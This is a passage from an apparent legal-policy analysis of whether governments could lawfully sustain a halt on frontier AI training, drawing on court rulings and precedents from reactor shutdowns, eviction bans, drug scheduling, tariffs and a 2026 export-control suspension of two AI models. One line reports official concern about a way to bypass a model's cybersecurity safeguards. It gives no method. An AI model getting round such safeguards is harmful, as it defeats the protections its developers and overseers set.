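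In *Sentencia 183/2021* (2021), Spain's Constitutional Court annulled a six-month emergency extension, although it found no fixed limit on the length or number of extensions. Congress had granted six in a row during the first wave of Covid, and the court treated such a series as a normal result of not knowing how long an emergency will last.

The judges required Congress to make a reasoned decision. Congress had to consider whether an extension was needed, how long it would have to last, and whether the planned measures matched that length. It also had to choose a period short enough to let it check on the government at intervals. The judges found that Congress had met only the first requirement. Congress gave no reasons of its own for choosing six months, so they took it to have adopted the government's: the measures needed stability, winter would make the epidemic worse, and vaccines would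 probably not control the virus within that time. The judges accepted that planning ahead was sensible, but saw no conflict between planning for six months and voting more often.

They put most weight on how uncertain the measures were. Congress had approved a list that included a night curfew and a limit of six people at gatherings, but it left the regional presidents to decide whether, when and for how long to apply most of them. Nobody could explain why six months was the right length for restrictions that might or might not be in force. Congress had also given up its control, because under Spanish law only the government can revoke an extension early.

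A Spanish training halt would avoid some of these objections. An order that stopped every run above a fixed size, throughout Spain and from the first day, would make clear what Congress was approving. The government would still have to explain why the halt needed six months and not two, and the judges did not say how long an extension could safely be. The worry about parliament losing control would also be weaker in a country like Britain, where Parliament can end emergency regulations at any time if both Houses agree.

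The Tribunal Constitucional refused to weigh the length of an extension against the need to protect public health, because it thought more frequent votes would not make the measures less effective. This step in its reasoning fits a training halt badly, because a halt must run without a gap and each vote is another chance for it to fail. A government could fairly argue that a longer extension protects the halt itself, but after this judgment it would have to persuade Congress to adopt that argument.

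Balaguer Callejón (2021), one of the judges who dissented from the ruling, wrote that the majority had used ideas foreign to constitutional theory and had contradicted forty years of the court's own case law. The ruling also came more than five months after the restrictions had ended, too late to affect them. If judges took as long over a training halt, a government could complete a six-month extension before learning that it was unlawful, and a company that won its case would already have lost those six months.

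### An emergency that may last for years

The strongest authority on the government's side comes from the European Court of Human Rights. After the attacks of September 2001, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Some detainees argued there was no real emergency, partly because the situation had no foreseeable end. They relied on the UN Human Rights Committee's view that derogations must be temporary.

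In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights said that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary. It pointed to Northern Ireland, where it had accepted that an emergency could continue for many years. A government defending a training halt in its twelfth month could cite this against the claim that an emergency must by definition be short.

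The detainees nevertheless won on the main point. The judges found the detention disproportionate because the government locked up foreign suspects but left British suspects, who might be just as dangerous, at liberty. A halt on AI training could face the same objection if it stopped one group of companies while equally capable rivals kept training. The judges also said that the length of an emergency may bear on whether the response to it is proportionate, so duration can still affect what a government may do about an emergency, though not whether one exists.

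The case was about derogation, which a training halt will often not need, and it does not settle how a British judge should read "urgent" in section 21. It would not have helped Evers or Whitmer either, because both lost under their own states' laws. In all of these cases, the wording of the domestic power mattered more than any general principle about how long an emergency can last.

### Who pays for idle chips?

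A court might uphold a long halt and still make the government pay for it. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from building sites was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe, so the agency stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it drew up a plan.

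The landowners argued that a complete ban was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted, because they could do nothing profitable with the land. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a judge must look at the property over its whole life, not at the 32 months of the ban alone, because land recovers its value when the ban ends. Courts should therefore weigh the circumstances, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

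He wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but the lower court had found that the agency reasonably needed 32 months to write its plan. A government that halted training while it prepared an AI law would have a similar defence, but that defence would weaken if the government made no progress on the law.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the majority had counted the wrong period, because later restrictions and a court order had kept the owners from building for almost six years. Serial renewal raises the same problem. A judge could assess each 30-day order separately or treat all 25 as one two-year ban. Companies would argue that they are one ban, which seems more realistic if the government had planned a two-year pause from the start.

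Applying *Tahoe-Sierra* to AI chips takes some caution, because chips age much faster than land. If a chip loses its value evenly over five years, a 30-day halt would use up less than 2 percent of that value, and a two-year halt would use up 40 percent. The lost value would not return when the halt ended, so the argument that the property recovers its value would be much weaker.

A halt on frontier training need not leave the chips idle. Unless the order also forbade it, the owner could use them to run existing models for customers or to train smaller ones, and might lose very little if demand for computing stayed high. A company with a cluster usable only for very large runs would have a stronger claim than one that could rent its chips out the next day. Many developers rent their computing power from others, so the party that lost money might be a data-centre owner, or a developer tied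 to a contract for chips it could no longer use as planned. A company that built its cluster after governments began discussing halts would find it harder to say that it had expected to train without interruption.

If the American government confiscated a cluster of chips, it would probably owe the owner the cluster's value from the first day. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers who had to set aside part of their crop for the government, the Supreme Court held that physically taking movable property requires compensation just as taking land does. If the government only banned certain training runs, it might owe nothing even after two years.

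The European Convention similarly distinguishes between taking property and controlling its use. A government that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. A control on use must have a basis in law, serve the general interest and strike a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. Compensation is one factor in that balance, but a control can be lawful without it. Germany's constitutional court required some compensation when the country abandoned nuclear power, but it was applying the German constitution. The Convention protects what a company already has, so a company would have a much weaker claim for the profits of a model it never trained than for its chips.

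The length of a restriction can upset the balance between the public interest and owners' rights. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm had permission to expropriate two properties, and that permission stayed in force for 23 years in one case and 8 in the other. Bans on construction lasted 25 and 12 years. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by ten votes to nine, because the owners carried an excessive burden and had no way to ask for a shorter period or for compensation. A two-year halt is far shorter, but two years is a much larger share of a chip's life than of a building's.

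Renewal might help the government here if companies can argue their case before each new order and perhaps win an exemption for less dangerous work. The Swedish owners had no such opportunity. British ministers would have to consider this balance at every renewal, when they declare the new regulations compatible with human rights. They could do so fairly easily for a ban on large training runs, but would find it much harder for an order confiscating the chips without payment.

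## What happened when earlier measures had to outlast their emergency basis?

In June 2011 Germany's orders to shut its oldest nuclear reactors expired seven weeks before the law that closed them for good took effect. The reactors stayed off in between because their owners chose not to restart them. In the United States, the government extended a temporary drug ban for seven years before making it permanent, and it reimposed a set of expiring tariffs under another statute overnight. The Supreme Court ended its eviction ban. The Australian state of Victoria raised the time limit on its Covid emergency twice and then replaced it with a new law.

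None of these measures concerned AI, and five cases are too few to say how often such a changeover works. But they provide actual dates for a step that a government planning a long training halt would have to take.

### Germany's seven weeks without a ban

A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Four days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of five states announced that Germany's seven oldest operating reactors would shut down during a safety review. The states supervise the reactors, so each had to issue its own orders. On 18 March, Hesse told the energy company RWE to stop its reactor Biblis A for three months and not to restart Biblis B, which was already off for maintenance.

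Hesse relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, as Wieland explains in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*. The section gives regulators an ordinary supervisory power to stop a reactor that may be dangerous. It sets no fixed duration, so the three-month limit came from the orders themselves.

The government decided within the three months, announcing on 30 May that the seven reactors, and an eighth that was out of service, would never restart. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the phase-out law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. But the orders had expired on 18 June and the law came into force only on 6 August, so RWE had the right to run Biblis B for the 49 days in between.

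Hesse's parliament later investigated the shutdown, and its report, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016), reprints the letters of that June. On 6 June RWE's chief executive, Jürgen Großmann, reminded Hesse's premier, Volker Bouffier, that the company could soon restart Biblis B, and asked when he would receive a letter saying that Bouffier would prevent it. Großmann told the inquiry that a restart would have made no economic sense if officials had banned it again shortly afterwards, and that he also wanted a document to show his shareholders. Bouffier replied that he assumed RWE would not restart the reactor, and warned that the state's nuclear regulator would act if it did.

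It is unclear what the regulator could have done. One of its officials had told the plant's managers that they needed no approval to restart, but that a restart was unwelcome. Hesse hoped that the federal environment ministry would supply a legal strategy. In letters of 10 and 17 June, the ministry denied that it had taken over the decision from the states. The two governments were therefore arguing about who was responsible for the halt in the week it expired.

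RWE had little to gain from a restart. It had already planned to take Biblis A off the grid for maintenance from 17 June until the end of January. Biblis B could have generated about 1.5 million megawatt-hours in 49 days at full power, worth roughly €73 million at the wholesale prices of the time, before fuel, tax and other costs. Hesse's environment minister, Lucia Puttrich, thought the company had weighed this income against the harm to its reputation.

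In practice, RWE's compliance had been voluntary for even longer. It sued on 1 April, and in Germany a lawsuit normally suspends an official order unless the authority has demanded immediate enforcement. Hesse had not, so RWE could probably have restarted Biblis A in April, at least until Hesse made that demand.

Hesse's highest administrative court ruled for RWE in February 2013. It found that the ministry had issued the orders without hearing the company or establishing any concrete danger at Biblis. It also found that the ministry had pointed to a decision by politicians in Berlin instead of exercising its own judgment, and had not considered whether the shutdown was proportionate. The federal court refused to hear an appeal, which left RWE free to seek damages. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* reports that the company put its losses at over €1 billion for 2011 alone.

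Two other operators, E.ON and EnBW, obeyed the orders without suing. They later claimed damages, but courts in Hanover and Bonn rejected the claims in 2016, partly because the companies could have suspended the orders by challenging them at the time. A careful lawyer would therefore advise an AI developer to sue in the first week of a halt, even if the developer intended to comply.

The phase-out law did much better in court than the orders. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the legislature could react to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. Hesse's ministry had lost partly because it lacked evidence of such a danger. Parliament may decide that a country should tolerate less risk, while a regulator that enforces existing licences needs a specific reason to stop a particular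 plant. A government that worries about future training runs but has little proof about any single one could likewise defend an Act more easily than an order.

The judges did require compensation for some of the electricity that two companies could no longer produce. They also required it for investments made by operators between December 2010, when parliament extended the reactors' lives, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the shutdown. Later investments didn't qualify because the operators had been warned. The legislature had until June 2018 to fix the law, but the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) found that it still hadn't done so. In 2021, ten years after the reactors stopped, the government agreed to pay the four operators about €2.4 billion.

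### An eviction ban that survived because it was about to end

In March 2020 the US Congress passed an Act banning evictions from certain properties for 120 days, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Alabama Ass'n of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). The ban expired in July, while Congress was arguing about its next relief package. About six weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed a broader ban by emergency order.

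The CDC based its eviction ban on a 1944 law that lets it take measures against the spread of disease between states. The law sets no time limit on these measures, so the agency chose its own end date, 31 December 2020. Congress extended the ban by one month. The CDC then extended it three times, the last time to 31 July 2021.

Landlords sued, and in June 2021 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the ban in place. One of the five, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its authority, according to the Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). He voted to keep the ban because it had only a few weeks left and because that time would allow officials to distribute rental assistance in a more orderly way. He added that a further extension would need new legislation.

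An unlawful order had stayed in force because it had an end date. A judge who doubted a 30-day training halt might also prefer to let it expire, especially if stopping it early could release a dangerous model. The judge would have less reason to wait if the government had already said it would renew the order.

President Biden asked Congress for an extension two days before the ban was due to end. House leaders could not get enough votes before the summer recess, and the ban lapsed. On 3 August the CDC issued a new order that would last until 3 October and apply only in areas with high rates of infection, which by then included most of the country. Biden admitted that most legal scholars expected the order to fail in court, but he thought the litigation would give officials time to pay out more rental assistance.

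The new order lasted 23 days before the Supreme Court blocked it on 26 August, by six votes to three. The majority wrote that it "strains credulity" to find such sweeping authority in a decades-old law about measures like fumigation and pest extermination, as the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court blocks eviction moratorium, cites lack of CDC authority* reports. The federal ban could continue only if Congress specifically authorised it, and Congress never did.

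The new order was narrower than the old one, and infections had risen since June, but neither fact helped because the objection was to the CDC's power to ban evictions at all. A president who stretched an old statute to cover AI training could expect the same objection, and rewriting the order in response to the latest incident would not remove it.

### Seven years of temporary drug control

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, and chemists can alter its molecule slightly to make drugs with similar effects. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban these variants one at a time, and producers switched to new ones. On 6 February 2018 it banned the whole family, defined by chemical structure. The ban was a temporary order under the Controlled Substances Act, which allows such orders to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". An order lasts two years, and the government can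 add a third year if it has begun the process for permanent control.

That process includes a scientific evaluation of the drug, which was hardly possible for thousands of molecules that nobody had yet made. The DEA needed Congress to ban the family permanently.

President Trump signed the first extension on 6 February 2020, the day the order was due to expire. Congress extended the ban at least nine times, often through a clause in a budget law. One extension lasted about three weeks and another two years. Most members supported the ban but disagreed about its consequences. Critics objected to long mandatory sentences for substances that might turn out to be harmless, and scientists complained about the permits they needed to study these substances.

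The House passed a permanent version in 2023, but the Senate did not take it up. Both chambers passed the HALT Fentanyl Act in 2025, the Senate by 84 votes to 16 and the House by 321 to 104. The Act also made research permits easier to obtain. Trump signed it on 16 July, 2,717 days after the first order. Without the Act, the drug ban would probably have lapsed on 30 September, when the last extension was due to run out and the cybersecurity information law lapsed in a budget dispute.

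The extension laws were holding acts, short Acts that keep a restriction in force while legislators prepare a full law. They prevented the ban from lapsing, but they also removed the pressure to settle the argument about penalties, so Congress could leave it open for seven years. A holding act for a training halt could have the same effect, and a halt presented as temporary could last much longer than legislators had said it would.

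The drug ban also had protections that a training halt would probably lack. The Controlled Substances Act bars courts from directly reviewing a temporary order, although defendants can still challenge it at trial. If the ban had lapsed, prosecutors could have used an older law against drugs that closely resemble banned ones. They would have had to prove the resemblance in each case, but producers would not have been free to sell.

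### Victoria's six-month cap

Victoria's public health law let the state's health minister declare an emergency for up to four weeks and extend it by up to four weeks at a time, up to a total of six months. The minister declared one over Covid on 16 March 2020. The six-month limit would have ended it in September, during Melbourne's second lockdown.

The state government asked Parliament for up to twelve more months. It had no majority in the upper house, and the few small-party members who held the deciding votes would agree to only six. In March 2021 Parliament added nine more months, which took the total to 21 and moved the deadline to mid-December.

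The government introduced a replacement bill in late October, seven weeks before the deadline. In November a former Labor minister who had been staying away from Parliament returned to vote against it. The government then had to win over another upper house member and accept further amendments. Parliament passed the bill on 2 December after an all-night debate, and the new regime replaced the old emergency late on 15 December. France had made a similar change in 2017, when a permanent counter-terrorism law replaced its state of emergency.

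Under Victoria's new law, the premier can declare a pandemic and extend the declaration by up to three months at a time, with no limit on its total length. In return, the health minister must publish reasons for each order, and a parliamentary committee can examine it. The government let the last pandemic declaration expire in October 2022.

Parliament had thus replaced a strict six-month cap with no cap. But the old cap had given a handful of upper house members three chances to bargain with the government in 21 months. Over the same period the minister had to extend the declaration at least 22 times, and no extension needed a vote. The upper house members seem to have used their few votes well. They halved the government's first request and obtained changes to the replacement law.

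Victoria's Supreme Court rejected a café owner's challenge to Melbourne's night curfew in November 2020, and the High Court of Australia rejected a challenge to the lockdown at about the same time.

### Tariffs that changed their legal basis overnight

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had used it to tax imports from most of the world. Hours later he imposed a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump’s temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026).

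Section 122 lets a president impose tariffs of up to 15 percent when the country has serious balance-of-payments deficits, which broadly means it owes other countries more than it receives from them. The tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress passes an Act to extend them. They began on 24 February and were due to end just after midnight on 24 July.

Congress did not extend the tariffs. Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down by Supreme Court* that few people had expected it to, with midterm elections approaching and voters unhappy about the cost of living. The administration turned to section 301 of the same Act, which permits tariffs on a country only after officials find that it engages in unfair trade practices. The 150 days gave officials time to prepare those findings.

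New tariffs replaced the old ones on the day they expired. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) describes rates of 10 to 12.5 percent on imports from 60 economies that the administration said had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Those economies supply more than 99 percent of American imports, although the administration exempted many products. Section 301 tariffs normally end after four years, almost ten times the old limit, unless an industry that benefits from them asks for more time.

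The administration had changed its grounds for the tariffs from the balance of payments to forced labour, and most importers went on paying a similar tax. An expiry date on one power does little to restrain a government that can turn to another. S&P Global's *Picture this* (2026) points out that the administration can add or change tariffs under several statutes without new legislation. Trade law offers an unusual number of such alternatives. To continue an AI halt in the same way, a government would first have to find a second statute that covers training.

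The section 122 tariffs also stayed in force after a court ruled against them. On 7 May the Court of International Trade held them unlawful by two votes to one, according to Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026). Trump had justified the tariffs mainly by citing trade and current account deficits, but the majority held that Congress had meant something narrower in 1974. The ruling protected only the three importers who had proved their case, and an appeals court suspended that protection five days later, as Flexport's *The CIT's Section 122 Tariff Ruling* (2026) explains. Officials kept collecting the tariff from all importers. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that two businesses have urged the appeals court to preserve the May ruling. The appeal was apparently undecided when the tariffs expired.

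If the importers win, the government can refund their money with interest. It was already returning about $166 billion that it had collected under the emergency powers law, according to the National Law Review's *US Tariff Update* (2026). A court could also make a government pay for an unlawful training halt, but the money would not restore a developer's lead over a competitor that had kept training in another country.

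### The five cases side by side

The table shows the number of days between the day the first temporary order took effect and the day a lasting basis replaced it. The eviction ban never got a lasting basis and ended 356 days after the CDC's first order.

| Measure | First time limit | Days to a lasting basis | Extensions | Gap in force | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Three months, set by the orders | 141 | None | 49 days, but no reactor restarted | Orders unlawful; law mostly upheld, with compensation |
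| US evictions, 2020–21 | About four months, set by the CDC | Never | Four, then a new order | About six weeks in 2020 and three days in 2021 | Supreme Court ended the ban |
| US fentanyl variants, 2018–25 | Two years, set by statute | 2,717 | At least nine, all by Congress | None of any significance | Statute barred direct review of the order |
| Victoria's Covid emergency, 2020–21 | Six months in total, set by statute | 639 | Parliament raised the cap twice | None | Challenges failed |
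| US section 122 tariffs, 2026 | 150 days, set by statute | 150, under an older statute | None | None | Ruled unlawful, but collected until they expired |

Under a 30-day limit like Britain's, Germany would have needed five consecutive orders to reach its phase-out law. Victoria would have needed 22, and the drug ban 91.

Germany's 141 days may be close to the fastest that a democracy can write and pass a law on this scale through normal procedures. The law arrived seven weeks late even though conditions favored speed. The government had a large majority, and the main opposition parties were unlikely to oppose a second phase-out law because they had passed the first in 2002. The 2002 law also gave the drafters a model, since it already allotted each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing. They mainly had to cancel the extra amounts that parliament had granted in 2010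 and add closing dates.

An AI law would need more new drafting. Legislators would have to define which training runs it covers, choose or create a regulator, and decide how companies can appeal. They could take some of the wording from vetoed or stalled bills. But a government that issued its first halt without a draft law would be unlikely to move as fast as Germany did, and even at that speed it would go past the fourth renewal under the UK Act.

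### What decided whether a measure survived

A majority helped only when the government could assemble it before the deadline. Victoria's government had a thin and unreliable majority, but it introduced its bill seven weeks early and could absorb the loss of a vote. Biden's allies also narrowly controlled both houses of Congress in July 2021, but with two days' notice they couldn't pass even a simple extension. Supporters of the drug ban couldn't agree on a permanent text for years, but they agreed on the ban itself, so they could always find the votes to extend it for another few months.

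The drug ban suggests separating the question of whether to continue an AI halt from that of what the final law should contain. Legislators who disagree about liability or testing might still vote for a holding act that only continues the halt. It would work best if they passed it before the first order expired. The drawback, as the drug ban also suggests, is that the final law may take years.

The government's choice of legal basis mattered almost as much. Victoria relied on a law that Parliament had written for public health emergencies, and its restrictions survived. Hesse's orders, the CDC's measure and the section 122 tariffs all relied on wording that judges found too narrow, but the Hesse orders and the tariffs still served their purpose. The Hesse ruling came 18 months after the phase-out law had made the orders irrelevant, and the tariff ruling helped only three importers. A temporary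 measure can be unlawful and still last long enough, provided that judges are slow or cautious and a measure with a sounder legal basis soon replaces it.

The German case was the only one decided by compliance during the gap. The four companies that owned the reactors all expected to deal with the same ministries for decades, and most had other reactors whose closing dates the government was still settling. They also knew that the final law would come within weeks. An association of landlords has no such long-term relationship with ministries to protect, and the realtors sued over every version of the eviction ban.

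Like the reactor operators, AI developers are few, well known and dependent on official goodwill. But a developer that resumed training during a gap could finish its next model first and take customers from those that waited, whereas E.ON would have lost nothing by staying shut if RWE had restarted Biblis B. Each AI company would therefore have to trust the others to hold back, and might resume simply because it suspected that a competitor already had.

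### Reactors cannot leave the country

Hesse's officials would have known within minutes if Biblis B had restarted, because the plant reported to them and its electricity would have appeared on the grid. An eviction is also hard to hide, since a landlord normally needs a court order and an officer to carry it out. Governments could therefore enforce both bans with existing institutions.

Frontier training needs thousands of chips and as much power as a town, so a company can't easily hide the building. But the same chips can run existing models for customers, and an outside observer would struggle to tell whether they were doing that or training a new one. Officials would need access to the company's records, the chips themselves or employees willing to talk.

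In this respect the drug ban is probably a better guide than the reactors. Producers can hide a drug, move its production abroad or redesign the molecule. The DEA responded to redesigned molecules by banning a family of substances instead of named ones, which also covered some harmless molecules. Similarly, a halt on all AI training runs above a certain size stops a company from escaping an order by renaming its model or making small changes, but it also covers large runs that might pose little danger.

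A half-trained model is far easier to move than a reactor. Suppose it has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the company stores 12 bytes for each so that it can resume where it stopped. The file would be 12 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in less than three hours. A company with spare chips in another country could then continue training there. If the halt had also prohibited such transfers, a one-day gap in its legal force would still give the company enough time to make one. A later law could not bring the model back, but a government could still punish the company or forbid it to sell the result at home.

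The effect of a gap on runs that stay in the country depends on how much training they have left. Suppose a halt interrupts many 90-day runs at random points. About 3 percent of them could finish during a three-day gap, like the one in the eviction ban, and 54 percent could finish during a 49-day gap, as in Germany. If engineers needed a week to get the chips working together again, none could finish during the short gap and 47 percent could finish during the long one.

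These figures assume that every company tries to resume, but Großmann's reasoning at RWE suggests that many would not. He saw no point in restarting a reactor that officials would soon shut again. A developer with 80 days of training left would have even less reason to resume for seven weeks, because an unfinished model earns nothing, whereas a reactor sells electricity from the day it restarts. A developer with only ten days left would be the most tempted to resume.

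A government that expected a gap could reduce the temptation to train during it by announcing early that the coming law would forbid companies to release or use any large model trained in the meantime. Some legislatures could not easily apply such a rule to training that was legal at the time, but a ban on future use is less open to that objection than a fine for past training. Companies would also have to believe that the law would pass. RWE had reason to believe this when it left Biblis B switched off, because there was a cabinet decision and the government had a huge parliamentary majority. American landlords went back to court in August 2021 with a Supreme Court justice's written opinion that the eviction ban was unlawful.

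## Can emergency powers do more than bridge the gap to an AI law?

Many officials see emergency law as a stopgap until ordinary legislation passes. The Cabinet Office calls British emergency regulations a temporary solution at most, and the UK's Covid inquiry would use them only until Parliament passes something better. If emergency law can do no more than that, a government could use it to start a two-year pause in frontier training but would need another law to complete the pause.

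The argument assumes that emergency orders expire within weeks, that the case for urgency weakens as months pass, and that the law restricts what an order can contain. All three premises largely hold for Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. Elsewhere, governments have kept quickly made restrictions in force for months or years without a renewal vote. But those measures relied on laws that already covered the restricted activity, and hardly any law covers frontier training.

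### What British emergency regulations cannot contain

Section 23 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* limits the criminal penalties that emergency regulations can create. The maximum prison sentence is three months, and the maximum fine is "level 5 on the standard scale". In England and Wales, level 5 changed from £5,000 to an unlimited fine in March 2015. It is still £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland, which would be negligible for an AI company.

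Only magistrates, or a sheriff in Scotland, can try these offences. In England, prosecutors normally have six months to bring a charge in a magistrates' court, and emergency regulations cannot alter criminal procedure. A company that hid a training run for seven months could therefore probably escape prosecution under the regulations, even if investigators later found complete records of it.

The low criminal penalties are a weaker reason to doubt emergency law than they first appear, because ministers have other ways to enforce a halt. Section 23 restricts criminal offences but doesn't mention civil penalties, so regulations might impose a fine based on a company's turnover, though a judge could see this as a way around the limit. The government could also ask the High Court for an injunction, and an executive who defied it could go to prison for up to two years for contempt of court. Alternatively,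 regulations could let officials cut off a data centre's electricity.

It would be much harder to build an institution with emergency regulations. They can give powers to inspectors and even create a tribunal, but those powers end with the regulations on day 30. Few engineers would leave their jobs to join an inspectorate that might close at the end of the month. The Act also requires ministers to appoint emergency coordinators for the parts and regions that the regulations cover. These coordinators make sense for a flood but would add little to the supervision of a few data centres.

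### An emergency measure with no end date

The European Union froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 27 member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so any one government could have released roughly €210 billion by refusing.

On 12 December 2025 the Council, in which national governments vote, put the freeze on a new legal basis. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation". The European Parliament has no vote on these measures, and the Council can adopt them by qualified majority (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). Hungary and Slovakia therefore lost their veto.

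The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) describes the prohibition on moving the assets as "exceptional and temporary" but gives no end date. Before the prohibition ends, Russia must have stopped the war and paid reparations large enough to rebuild Ukraine without harming the EU's economy, and its actions must no longer pose a serious economic risk to the EU. The European Commission has to review the regulation by the end of 2026 and every 12 months after that, but the review does not automatically trigger a vote. The Council must amend the regulation on a proposal from the Commission to wind the measures down.

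Before December, a government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Now it needs a proposal from the Commission and votes from at least 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The Council had to argue only once that the matter was urgent. It cited recent violations of nine member states' airspace and warned that Russia would use any released money for more such attacks. The annual review is about whether the economic danger persists, which is easier to show in the fourth year than urgency would be.

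It is still unclear whether this is lawful. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze has become permanent in practice and is really foreign policy, which requires unanimity. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly asked that the decision not become a precedent. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports that Russia's central bank has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation (case T-150/26). The case was still at an early stage in October, when judges let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join it, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

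This is an emergency power, and it disproves the general claim that such powers must expire quickly. The Council could perhaps use it to stop frontier training too. It reasoned that released money would pay for sabotage, which would damage the economy. It could similarly argue that frontier training produces models that attack computer networks, with similar damage. But the Council had years of evidence about Russia and would have much less about a training run that hadn't started. A ban on training would also stop very little, because most frontier training happens outside the EU.

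### Twenty months on the ground

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. It used an emergency order, which US aviation law permits when the agency believes air safety requires immediate action. The order had no expiry date. The FAA lifted it 616 days later, on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned the flight-control software and the agency had set new pilot training requirements. If each order had been limited to 30 days, the FAA would have had to issue 21 of them to ground the plane for that long.

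Congress never voted on the grounding. It reformed aircraft certification in December 2020, but the FAA had already cleared the plane to fly, so the emergency order was not a bridge to a new law.

The grounding of Boeing's plane could last because an airliner may not fly without the regulator's approval. Once the FAA withdrew that approval, Boeing had to show that the plane was safe, and nobody had to prove every month that the danger was still urgent. An AI developer needs no licence to start a training run, so a government that wants to stop one has to justify the prohibition.

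Although the grounding was long, it also left Boeing free to keep building the plane. Boeing did so for ten months, parking the finished jets, and then chose to suspend production in January 2020. An AI order modelled on the grounding would stop a company from releasing a model but let it train the next one.

### How Washington took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, without declaring a new emergency or asking Congress. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* explains that the company could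 not separate American users from foreign ones. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the legal instrument as an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technology. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

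About two weeks into the restriction, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It ended the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then, Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

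Commerce used a permanent export law rather than an emergency power, and the letter could have stayed in force beyond June without a vote. But its legality is doubtful. As Harvard Law Review points out, export rules cover the "release" of a technology to a foreigner, and someone who types a question into a model never sees the technology behind it. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later. The episode is good evidence that a government can act fast under an old statute, but 18 days is too short to show whether such an order could survive for two years.

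Export law could restrict training only indirectly. A model's weights, or parameters, are much closer to a "technology" than its answers are. Commerce could therefore probably bar a laboratory's foreign employees from working on an unfinished model. This would slow down any company that depends on them, but American citizens and permanent residents could keep working on the model. Britain has similar export powers, but NEPIC notes that they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology.

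American export controls are a better example of emergency power lasting for years. The previous export statute lapsed in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep its regulations in force. Presidents renewed that emergency every year until Congress passed the 2018 Act. The emergency only bridged the gap between statutes, but it did so for 17 years, longer than most proposed AI pauses. The arrangement lasted because licensing officers, lists of controlled goods and written rules already existed, so each president only had to keep them going. A president who halted AI training would start without any of these.

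### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against general-purpose models, the kind that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic build. It can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

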